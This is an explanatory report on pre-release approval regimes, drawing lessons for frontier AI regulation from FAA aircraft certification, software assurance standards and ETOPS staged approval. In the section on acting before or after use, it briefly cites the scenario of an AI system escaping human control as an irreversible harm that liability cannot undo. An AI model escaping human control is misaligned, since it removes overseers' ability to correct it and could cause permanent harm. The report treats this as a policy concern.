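# Certification milestones and mandatory review before release: what aviation and other safety-critical sectors offer for advanced AI

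## What it means to require permission before use

In many industries where failures can kill people, a manufacturer may not put a new product into use until a public authority has agreed that it is safe enough. Commercial aviation is the standard example. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, nobody may operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate in effect, so a newly designed airliner cannot carry passengers until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it. Drugs, many medical devices, nuclear reactors and, in some places, driverless cars are subject to similar rules.

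New AI models mostly do not need permission before use. In most countries the company that built a model may release it when it chooses, on its own judgement of the risks. In September 2026 US senators were still negotiating over a government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out what he called an early outline of possible legislation. People outside the company responded coolly to it, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

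Some of these proposals borrow openly from aviation. Comparing them requires defining a few terms, because people use "licence", "certification" and "audit" for quite different arrangements, only some of which can stop a release.

### Forms of permission

Registration is the weakest form. A firm puts itself or its product on an official list, and the authority does not judge safety. Makers of medical devices, for instance, must register their establishments with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and verify the entry every autumn, according to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*. Notification is stricter. The firm describes a particular product or event to the authority, usually in advance, and often has to wait for a set period in case the authority objects.

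In an audit, someone outside the responsible team checks whether a firm does what a rule or plan requires. The audit's value depends heavily on which rule or plan is used. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed a federal framework that the AI company OpenAI proposed in June 2026, and objected that its annual audits would test a developer's compliance with the developer's own safety framework. The developer would also hire and pay the auditor. A clean result would show that the company had followed its safety framework, but not that the framework was adequate.

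Licensing a firm gives permission to the organisation. Under the U.S. Code, an airline needs an operating certificate whatever aircraft it flies, and it may not fly in violation of the certificate's terms.

Approval and certification attach permission to the product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating AI on the FAA's model, defines approval regulation as barring a firm from legally marketing a product, or in some cases even developing it, until a regulator has explicitly agreed on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. Certification is a narrower concept, a formal finding by an authority, or a body acting for it, that a product meets stated requirements and may therefore be used. In practice, the two differ in how much is left to decide at the end. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA "shall issue" a certificate for an aircraft design once it finds that the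 design meets the standards, so most of the hard choices are made when the standards are written. A drug regulator has more left to weigh, because a medicine with severe side effects may still be worth using for a serious disease.

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the US statute on how federal agencies make decisions, uses "license" to cover permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. The label on a proposal is therefore a poor guide to its force. It is more useful to know who has to act, what happens if the authority does not respond, and who has to prove what. The table gives the usual answers.

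| Form | Who must act | If the authority stays silent | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The firm files its details | The firm carries on | The firm proves nothing about safety |
| Notification | The firm describes the product and waits out any set period | The firm may go ahead | The authority must find grounds to object |
| Audit | The firm opens its records and an auditor reports | Use continues, unless another rule makes a clean audit a condition | The firm must show that it follows the rule or plan |
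| Licensing of a firm | The firm applies | The firm may not operate | The firm must show that it is fit to do the work |
| Approval | The firm applies, with evidence about the product | The firm may not sell the product | The firm must show that the product is safe enough |
| Certification | The firm applies, and the authority or its delegate makes a finding | Nobody may use the product | The firm must show that the product meets each requirement |

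Real regimes depart from these answers, most of all on what happens when the regulator does not respond. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year with a law that made firms submit evidence of a new drug's safety. But *Certified Safe* recounts that the law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, so a slow review worked in the applicant's favour. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, only after another drug disaster.

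Most medium-risk medical devices go through a procedure called premarket notification, which, despite its name, requires the FDA's approval in practice. The manufacturer must demonstrate, "to FDA's satisfaction" in the agency's words, that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and cannot sell it until the FDA sends a letter agreeing. Aviation law has another way of dealing with slow decisions. When a major step in certifying a design overruns its agreed time, the U.S. Code requires the matter to go automatically to managers at both the FAA and the applicant, but the delay does not entitle the applicant to a certificate.

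OpenAI's proposal makes testing compulsory but uses the opposite default. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that such a rule would constrain developers least when the evaluator is most overloaded, and suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the table's terms, the scheme is closer to notification than to approval, though it includes an unusually thorough inspection.

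The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. An inconclusive test keeps a product off the market if the applicant carries the burden, but lets it through if the authority does. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, supports a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. By its account, private verifiers would monitor the most powerful AI models, and if a verifier found one too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The government would have to persuade a judge to block a model, whereas an aircraft maker has to persuade the FAA to approve its aircraft.

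### Acting before use or afterwards

A government can also let firms release products without permission and respond after harm occurs. Under liability, injured people sue and the firm pays. Under a recall, the maker or the authority withdraws the product. Most regimes that require permission keep these tools as well. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires the holder of an aircraft design certificate to report listed failures, such as fires caused by a faulty system, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred.

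*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard economic account of when each approach works better. It compares liability and regulation on four points: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether the firm might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability gives a firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes a reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and the firm can draw on knowledge that no regulator has. This incentive fails when the harm would exceed the firm's assets. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $10 million. It has no financial reason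 to spend $50 million on removing the risk, even though the public would gain twenty times that. The incentive is also weaker when a firm may well never be sued, for example because the damage appears years later or nobody can trace its source.

Enforcement costs favor liability over regulation, because a court examines a firm's conduct only if harm occurs, while a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike. Shavell works out this difference in a simple model in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Regulators also make mistakes because they lack information. For these reasons, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that neither approach is better in general and that using both is usually better than using one.

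Whether a harm can be reversed matters separately from how large it is. Damages and recalls help only when something can still be put right. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the poisonous medicine, and they recovered the 234 gallons that were left, but by then the deaths had happened. Khan makes a similar point about AI, that liability for a biological attack or for an AI system that escapes human control would not undo the event.

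The drawback of requiring permission is delay. FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug application, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* estimates that testing and review together typically take seven or eight years. In the meantime, patients who would have benefited go without the drug, and they are harder to count than the victims of a bad one. Early rules may also be the wrong rules. Amodei, who now wants a regulator modelled on the FAA, cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In earlier years, Anthropic responded to this dilemma by supporting only disclosure requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of California's AI law, similarly warns that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies and a late one may leave society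 exposed.

For AI, these conditions favour different approaches. The worst harms that developers warn about would be permanent and too large for any company to pay for, which favours requiring permission before use. The companies hold most of the knowledge, which favours liability on Shavell's first point. But a permission regime can narrow this information gap, because an applicant that carries the burden of proof has to produce its evidence. *Certified Safe* counts this among the main attractions of approval. It only helps if the regulator employs people who can judge the evidence.

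### What there is to regulate in an AI model

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. They then tune it on much smaller and more selective data so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests or does particular kinds of work well. Because tuning can continue after release, the model in use next month may differ from the one tested.

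A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. In 2024 *Certified Safe* gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as examples, but none of them would qualify today.

Proposals often use two measures, training compute and benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, which makes it convenient for legislators. One bill before Congress in 2026 would impose reporting duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare how well models perform. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was once the most widely used benchmark, random guessing earns 25 per cent. GPT-2 XL, a model from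 before 2020, scored 32.4 per cent. By 2024 Gemini Ultra had reached 90 per cent, level with human experts answering questions in their own subjects.

"Use" can mean public or internal deployment. Public deployment means offering a model to customers or publishing its weights. Internal deployment means using it inside the company that built it, before or without release. An airliner earns no money until it flies, but a developer can use an unreleased model for its own software and research as soon as training ends. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) observed that developers often use models internally and test them with outside workers before wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment, and that a company might never intend to release some models. A model can also be stolen before release. Its weights are effectively a single computer file, and anyone who copies that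 file has a working copy of the model that the developer cannot recall. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore considers licences for development as a complement to licences for deployment, and *Certified Safe* would require the regulator's authorisation before training starts.

### Review triggers and pass standards

A rule that requires review of only some models must specify which models are reviewed and what they must show to pass. A review trigger is a measurable condition that obliges a developer to submit a model. The review ends in permission only if the model meets a separate condition, the pass standard.

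*Certified Safe* uses a threshold for planned training compute to determine which models enter the process, and a certification basis, a list of requirements that the regulator draws up for each model, to decide the result. Amodei's June proposal also uses compute as the trigger, and a model can be blocked for "unacceptable risks" in any of four areas. A later Anthropic draft, which leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

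Suppose a law requires review of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the pass standard concerns help with biological weapons. Reviewers give untrained volunteers a set of laboratory-planning problems. The model passes if volunteers who use it, with its safeguards switched on, solve at most 5 percentage points more of the problems than volunteers who use an ordinary search engine. A company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. This is above the trigger, so the company must submit Heron for review, although nobody has yet found anything wrong with it. In the test, volunteers solve 20 per cent of the problems with the search engine and 22 per cent with Heron. The difference is 2 points, so Heron passes and the company may release it.

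Now suppose a rival trains a model called Wren with only 6 × 10^25 operations but better data, and that Wren would have raised the volunteers' score by 15 points. Wren falls below the trigger, so no reviewer examines it or applies the pass standard, however strict that standard is.

Mistakes in the two rules thus have different consequences. If a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money before getting permission, but no later step in the process will catch a dangerous model that the trigger misses. A legislator can therefore accept a fairly crude trigger, provided that it errs towards catching too much and the reviewers can keep up with the queue. A pass standard needs to be more precise, because a model that meets it goes into use.

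## How an airliner is certified

Every new aircraft design needs the FAA's approval, however safe its manufacturer believes it to be. Deciding when to require a review is therefore simple, and most of the difficulty lies in setting the pass standard and proving that the aircraft meets it. An airliner normally needs four certificates before it can carry paying passengers: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft and an operating certificate for the airline.

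### From application to design approval

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a short public guide, divides the path to the type and production certificates into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies. Under the certification procedures in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, anyone may apply, and an aircraft application needs only a three-view drawing and any available preliminary data. The manufacturer can build a prototype, but it still needs an experimental certificate to fly it and cannot sell seats on it.

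The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of requirements that this design must meet. The list starts from the regulations in force on the day of the application, which protects the manufacturer from rules that change halfway through. However, an application for an airliner lapses after five years unless the FAA agreed to a longer period at the outset. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can ask for an extension, but must then meet the rules as they stood on a later date, no more than five years before it receives the certificate.

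Sometimes a design has a feature that the regulations' writers did not foresee. The FAA then adds special conditions, which are requirements for that product meant to make it as safe as a conventional one that meets the existing rules. GAO's *Electric Aircraft*, a report from the audit office of Congress, gives the example of an electric engine made by Safran. The engine regulations had no adequate standard for the high-voltage wiring between the engine's controller and its motor, so the FAA required Safran to protect the wiring against discharges that could start a fire. Safran still had to meet all the other applicable engine rules. The FAA can also accept a design that does not comply with a rule if other features make up for the lost safety, and it can grant an exemption when it finds that doing so is in the public interest.

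For each requirement, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, which may be a test, a calculation, an inspection or a simulation. The FAA checks that the method is technically sound and decides what result it will accept, so both sides know what would count as a pass before there are any results. The manufacturer can then start producing evidence that counts towards approval, but it still cannot put the aircraft to commercial use.

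The manufacturer tests the aircraft before the FAA does. The company must inspect the aircraft, test it on the ground and in flight, and show that it matches its drawings. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the company may not change anything between showing this and handing the aircraft over to the FAA. It also gives the FAA a report of its flight results, which for an airliner must be signed by the company's test pilot. The FAA then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, and its own pilots evaluate the aircraft in the air. Flight tests must stop if the company's pilot is unwilling to make a required test, or if someone finds a fault that would make further tests meaningless or too dangerous. The programme includes at least 150 hours of flying to check that the aircraft and its equipment work reliably, or at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine not used before on a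 certified aircraft.

At the end, the manufacturer certifies in writing that it has complied with every requirement. The FAA must agree that the design meets the certification basis, and must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The second finding guards against gaps in the requirements, which may by then be several years old. If the FAA makes both findings, the manufacturer is entitled to the type certificate. The certificate has no fixed expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it.

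An experienced manufacturer can get a more limited approval, a Class II provisional type certificate, slightly earlier. It must already hold a certificate for another aircraft in the same category, have flown a prototype for at least 100 hours, and have the official flight tests under way. The provisional certificate lasts 12 months and allows activities such as crew training and demonstrations, but not ordinary passenger service.

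### The factory, the aircraft and the airline

A type certificate approves a design but does not authorise anyone to operate an aircraft (GlobalSpec's textbook *Airworthiness*). It entitles the holder to seek the remaining permissions.

To obtain a production certificate, the manufacturer must show that it can repeatedly build aircraft that match the approved design. FAA staff audit the factory, its quality procedures and its control over materials and suppliers. The certificate permits mass production, but each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before it may carry passengers. To receive one, the aircraft must conform to the approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. An aircraft with a wrongly fitted part can fail this check even if its design is sound and its factory passed every audit.

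The airline's operating certificate covers what the manufacturer does not control, such as pilot training, maintenance and management. Even for an airline that already holds a certificate, federal rules require at least 100 hours of proving flights, without ordinary passengers, before a type enters airline service for the first time. A twin-engine aircraft then needs further approval to fly far from the nearest airport, and the permitted distance can increase if its engines prove reliable in service.

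### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known safety requirement for airliners is 14 CFR 25.1309, a section of the federal regulations that applies to most of an aircraft's systems and equipment. To comply, a manufacturer carries out a system safety assessment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the rule, describes this as a structured process for finding the risks in a design and showing that its systems meet the safety requirements. Engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and classify each of these failure conditions by its effect.

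The regulation limits how often each class may occur, but only in words such as "remote" and "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), provides the numbers, which the table lists with the software level that usually goes with each class.

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
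| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, or distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that 10 per cent of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible hazard to check this total proved onerous and somewhat impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft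 had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Only the first of these inputs describes how often aircraft crashed. The 10 per cent was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption that made the work manageable. The result depends heavily on that assumption. An aircraft with a thousand catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have one accident per million hours from those conditions alone, the same rate the British authority had counted from all causes.

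The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the total risk for an aircraft type can be much higher. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours altogether. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring. That fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", which is a failure that nobody expects in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. But a hundred such conditions would produce about nine accidents.

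The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed using them and the other requirements in the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. This service record is a better reason for keeping the figures than their original derivation, but it supports the requirements as a whole, not the figures alone.

Another requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. Designers therefore install backups and calculate the chance that the main system and all its backups fail. Suppose an aircraft would crash if both its hydraulic pumps failed, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one pump failure in every thousand has a cause that also disables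 the other pump, such as a fire or a burst tyre, the chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The guidance therefore tells manufacturers to look for such shared causes, including equipment installed too close together and mistakes in maintenance.

Hidden failures are a similar problem. Suppose instead that one pump is a backup that gives no warning when it breaks, and that mechanics check it every 1,000 flight hours. When the other pump fails, there is on average a 1 in 200 chance that the backup is already broken, so the aircraft loses both pumps about once in 20 million hours, fifty times more often than the limit allows. According to the FAA, the regulations until 2024 did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. The agency changed the rule after such failures contributed to accidents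 and incidents. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, limit the risk from those that remain, and make the necessary inspections a mandatory part of maintenance.

All these results are calculations that nobody can confirm by flying, because a billion hours is more than 110,000 years. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. It also expects engineering judgement, justified assumptions and data, and no experience suggesting that the failure can occur.

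### Software and the limits of the number

Failure rates make sense for parts that wear out or break, but software does not wear out. A programming error is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever the program receives certain inputs, so two computers running the same program can fail at the same moment.

Testing cannot find every error either. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can identify all the states a system might enter, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. The agency accepts a different kind of evidence, called development assurance, in which the manufacturer shows that it developed and checked the system in a disciplined way. The worse the possible consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process must be.

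The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. Its five levels range from Level A, for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure, to Level E, for software with no effect on safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. The objectives include planning, reviews and change control, and the developer must trace requirements through to the code and the tests. At higher levels, people other than the author must do more of the checking.

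The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. For example, an instruction might raise the panels that slow an aircraft after landing, but only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has set a lever. At Level C, the tests must run every instruction at least once, which a single test with both conditions true would do. Level B adds a test in which the panels stay down. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, so the developer would need one test with the lever set but the wheels off the ground, and another with the wheels on the ground but the lever unset.

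DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level. Meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours, and engineers do not enter such a figure for software in their calculations. The approach assumes that careful development leaves fewer serious errors. That is reasonable, but a program can correctly implement a mistaken requirement. The FAA therefore expects developers to check that the requirements are complete and correct, and to design the wider system so that it limits the effects of faults. The approach also assumes that developers can trace code to written requirements, which is hard for a trained neural network.

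Even in aviation, whether a critical system passes depends only partly on measured or calculated results. For software, the FAA relies largely on how the developer worked, so someone has to examine a great deal of engineering work.

### Who does the checking

The manufacturer's own staff do much of this examination. Federal law lets the FAA delegate testing, inspection and other certification work to qualified private individuals, and the agency also authorises whole companies to do such work. An engineer paid by the manufacturer may decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether part of the manufacturer's aircraft meets a requirement.

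The FAA relies on delegation mainly because of the volume of work. It received 16,788 certification projects between January 2018 and March 2026, about 2,000 a year, according to GAO. Delegation lets FAA staff supervise work they would otherwise have to do themselves. Another reason is that the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. In 2017 GAMA's *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, a handbook for applicants, described a gradual reduction in the FAA's direct involvement in their compliance work.

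Delegated engineers may hesitate to fail their employer's product, a concern that became prominent after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. They can decide whether a design meets a requirement, but they cannot change the requirement. Only the FAA may set special conditions, grant an exemption or approve a departure from its policy.

This division works only where settled requirements exist. The FAA told GAO that it could not yet safely delegate work on electric propulsion. It first wanted to gain more experience with the technology and to have policies that did not depend on special conditions or exemptions. Its own staff, few of whom are specialists, therefore have to do even routine checks on the least familiar aircraft. In July 2025 two FAA certification branches needed eight more employees with experience in electric propulsion. By March 2026 the agency said that shortages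 were not delaying these projects, although two manufacturers said that waiting for FAA staff could lengthen certification.

### How long it takes

Electric air taxis show how long certification can take when the technology is new. Most are small aircraft that take off vertically like a helicopter, then fly forward on wings. GAO found that by March 2026 the FAA had not certified any electric aircraft design with a pilot on board for commercial operations. The FAA had received 23 projects involving electric propulsion since 2018 and could not say when any of them would finish.

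Agreeing on the requirements has taken much of the time. Air taxis combine features of aeroplanes and helicopters, which have separate regulations. The FAA at first treated them as small aeroplanes, but in 2022 it moved them to a "special class", whose requirements it assembles from several existing regulations. Manufacturers had to change course suddenly. Of 14 air taxi projects in the special class, only those of Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation had received their requirements by March 2026. Companies complained to GAO that the FAA had no standard timetable for issuing the document that records the certification basis. FAA officials replied that some applicants had unrealistic expectations, and that some new companies had applied too early to get certification documents to show investors.

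Joby's schedule has slipped repeatedly. In December 2024 the company expected flight tests under a Type Inspection Authorization in 2025, FlightGlobal reported. In July 2026 it still planned to start commercial flights by the end of the year (Aviation Week, *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*). By November both Joby and Archer had moved their first commercial flights to 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). FAA pilots were due to train on Joby's aircraft in the first half of 2027, before beginning the official flight tests, and the company had announced no date for its type certificate.

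Both companies can fly their aircraft before then. A federal pilot programme lets Joby begin early operations in ten states before it has a type certificate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Joby Aviation Selected For White House Air Taxi Program* (2026). Joby has flown demonstrations in Texas and Florida, but a company executive said commercial flights under the programme would depend on substantial official flight testing. Archer received a certificate in November for piloted demonstrations in Los Angeles, using runways only. It must complete a piloted transition from vertical to wing-borne flight before it can seek permission for vertical take-offs under that arrangement.

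Congress is considering the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, which aims to make the process more predictable. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2026. Its supporters include Archer, Boeing and several industry associations (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan Curtis bill to update FAA certification process passes Senate committee*, 2026). A House committee approved an amended version in September. *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA would have 180 days to publish a certification plan for air taxis and similar aircraft. Within 270 days, it would have to publish expected time ranges for steps such as setting special conditions and answering exemption requests. It would also have to update its guidance on delegation.

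The time ranges would not be binding. Under the Senate version, the FAA could exclude complex matters from them, and applicants could not take the agency to court for missing a date, according to Ryan's *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines* (2026).

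## Permission that widens as evidence accumulates

Certification alone does not allow an airliner to fly every route. US rules require a twin-engine airliner to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, measured at its one-engine speed in still air, unless the FAA authorises it to fly further. The rules for doing so are called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". They are aviation's clearest example of staged approval, in which each step depends on evidence from the step before. Drug trials, new reactors and driverless cars are also approved in stages, based on different kinds of evidence.

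### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

A limit of this kind made sense for piston engines. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of ETOPS (DeSantis, 2013), reports that they failed about once in 4,000 flight hours in 1952. At that rate, an aircraft lost two engines about once in 8 million hours, so a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would average one such event every sixteen years. Jet engines were much more reliable, and by the early 1980s airlines wanted to fly twin-engine jets across the Atlantic without long detours.

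The FAA relaxed the limit gradually. Since 1977 it had allowed flights in the Caribbean to go up to 75 minutes from an airport. In February 1985 a TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute limit, with eleven FAA representatives on board. The more direct route saved only 76 nautical miles. In June the FAA published a process for approving flights up to 120 minutes from an airport.

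Early results were mixed. Boeing recorded 25 incidents in about 13,000 ETOPS flights up to December 1986, and in 21 of those incidents the plane turned back or diverted. Only six of the incidents happened more than 60 minutes from an airport. In three cases, maintenance mistakes led to oil shortages that forced crews to shut down an engine. An FAA official admitted being a little surprised by the number of engine problems.

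By 1987 manufacturers were asking for a 180-minute limit, which would open routes such as California to Hawaii. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study commissioned by the FAA found weaknesses in the existing rules. The 120-minute limit assumed still air, but a strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20 per cent or more. Equipment for suppressing a cargo fire might last little longer than the nominal 120 minutes. The FAA also did not require airlines to practise a long diversion on one engine, so the first one might happen with paying passengers on board. The agency at first resisted the pilots' union's request for the study, and released it a year later.

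In December 1988, the FAA allowed diversions of up to 180 minutes and tightened the conditions. Fire suppression had to last for the longest permitted diversion, and the engines had to meet a numerical standard. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) explains that the agency had previously approved aircraft for ETOPS without such a standard. Its engineers had reviewed every engine problem that occurred in service and required a correction for each. The numerical standard came only after three years of operations, and it supplemented these case-by-case reviews.

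An airline needs two approvals, one for the combination of aircraft and engine and one for its own maintenance, planning and crews. The table shows the main steps, with the airline experience normally required and the shutdown limits from the FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements* (14 CFR 21.4).

| Furthest from an airport | When the FAA introduced it | Limit on engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | What the airline normally needed first |
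|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05, then 0.02 once all ETOPS airlines have made the required corrections | 12 months' experience with the aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months of flights under the 120-minute limit |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 | Approval for 180 minutes |
| More than 180 minutes elsewhere | 2007 | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes, with further experience for the longest limits |

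The figures appear to be stable. ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, quoted the same 0.01 limit in a training sheet. The FAA's matching standards for new approvals still contained the 0.05 and 0.02 figures in September 2026. Those standards also normally require 250,000 engine-hours of service by the worldwide fleet before the first approval, although the FAA can accept fewer if other evidence compensates.

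The 2007 rule removed the general 180-minute ceiling for suitably equipped twin-engine aircraft. Regulators approved the Airbus A330 for 240 minutes in 2009, the Boeing 777 for 330 in 2011 and the Airbus A350 for up to 370 in 2014, according to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*.

### When engines miss the target

The shutdown rate is the number of in-flight shutdowns per engine-hour over the past 12 months. For the limits in section 21.4, manufacturers count every aircraft in the world with the same engine, including those that never fly far from land.

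Even this simple count needed a careful definition. United and Continental objected to a draft that they thought would include events in which nobody had shut down the engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) excluded engines that go out and relight automatically. It also excluded engines that keep running without producing the desired thrust, although some people had argued that an engine with no usable thrust should count. It included cases where a pilot briefly switches an engine off, even if the engine then runs normally.

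A fleet whose rate exceeds its limit does not automatically lose its approval. The aircraft and engine makers must send airlines the service information needed to lower the rate, such as inspection or modification instructions, and the FAA reviews their work. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that requires corrections or withdraws the approval. It can also decide that a high rate is itself unsafe, even if no single cause of it is unsafe.

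Airlines have their own, slightly higher thresholds. An airline that exceeds one must look for common causes or systematic faults in its ETOPS programme and report its findings. Whether or not it exceeds a threshold, it must report each unplanned shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours. The agency can shorten the airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its approval, but has promised not to revoke an approval solely because of a high shutdown rate.

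The reason is that small fleets produce erratic rates. In the FAA's example, an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014, above the 0.01 limit, and that shutdown stays in the average for a year. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay within the limit. Even if the small airline's engines failed at a true rate of exactly 0.01, it would have at least one shutdown in about half of all years, so automatic revocation would often punish it for bad luck.

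The drawback is that nobody can say in advance how high a shutdown rate would end an approval. The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA for that figure and did not get one. In practice, the shutdown rate has to meet a fixed threshold before an approval is extended, but a high rate afterward is a reason to investigate.

### The chance of losing both engines

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, each engine stops about once in 50,000 hours. Suppose a twin makes a seven-hour flight and would need three hours to reach an airport after losing an engine at any point. The chance that one of its two engines stops is:

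2 × 7 ÷ 50,000 = 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600

The remaining engine must then run for three hours. The chance that it also stops is:

3 ÷ 50,000 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of these figures, about 1 in 60 million flights. This overestimates the chance of two independent failures, because an aircraft spends much of its flight closer to an airport. The same calculation for a twin with 1952 piston engines, one hour from an airport, gives about 1 in 1.1 million. A jet on a 180-minute route is therefore about fifty times less likely to lose both engines independently than a piston twin within the old limit.

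The shutdown rate enters the calculation twice, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA used this relationship in 2003 to justify going beyond 180 minutes. Its risk index multiplies the length of a route by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. For a 5,500-mile route with an average diversion of 800 miles, both in nautical miles, the index is:

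5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760

At a shutdown rate of 0.01, the index would still be 1,760 with an average diversion of 3,200 miles. The FAA concluded that, at this rate, independent engine failures no longer needed to determine how far a twin could fly. The limit would instead depend on whichever other system ran out first, such as cargo fire suppression. European authorities preferred a sliding scale that lowered the permitted shutdown rate from 0.014 to 0.01 as the diversion time rose from three to ten hours.

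All these figures assume that engines fail independently, but the FAA warned that the biggest threat comes from failures that are not independent. An Eastern Air Lines jet nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had fitted the same part wrongly on each. Volcanic ash severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747 over Alaska. An Air Canada 767 in 1983 and an Air Transat A330 in 2001 ran out of fuel and landed without power. If one engine shutdown in a thousand had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both in the seven-hour example would be about eighteen times higher, at roughly 1 in 3.4 million flights.

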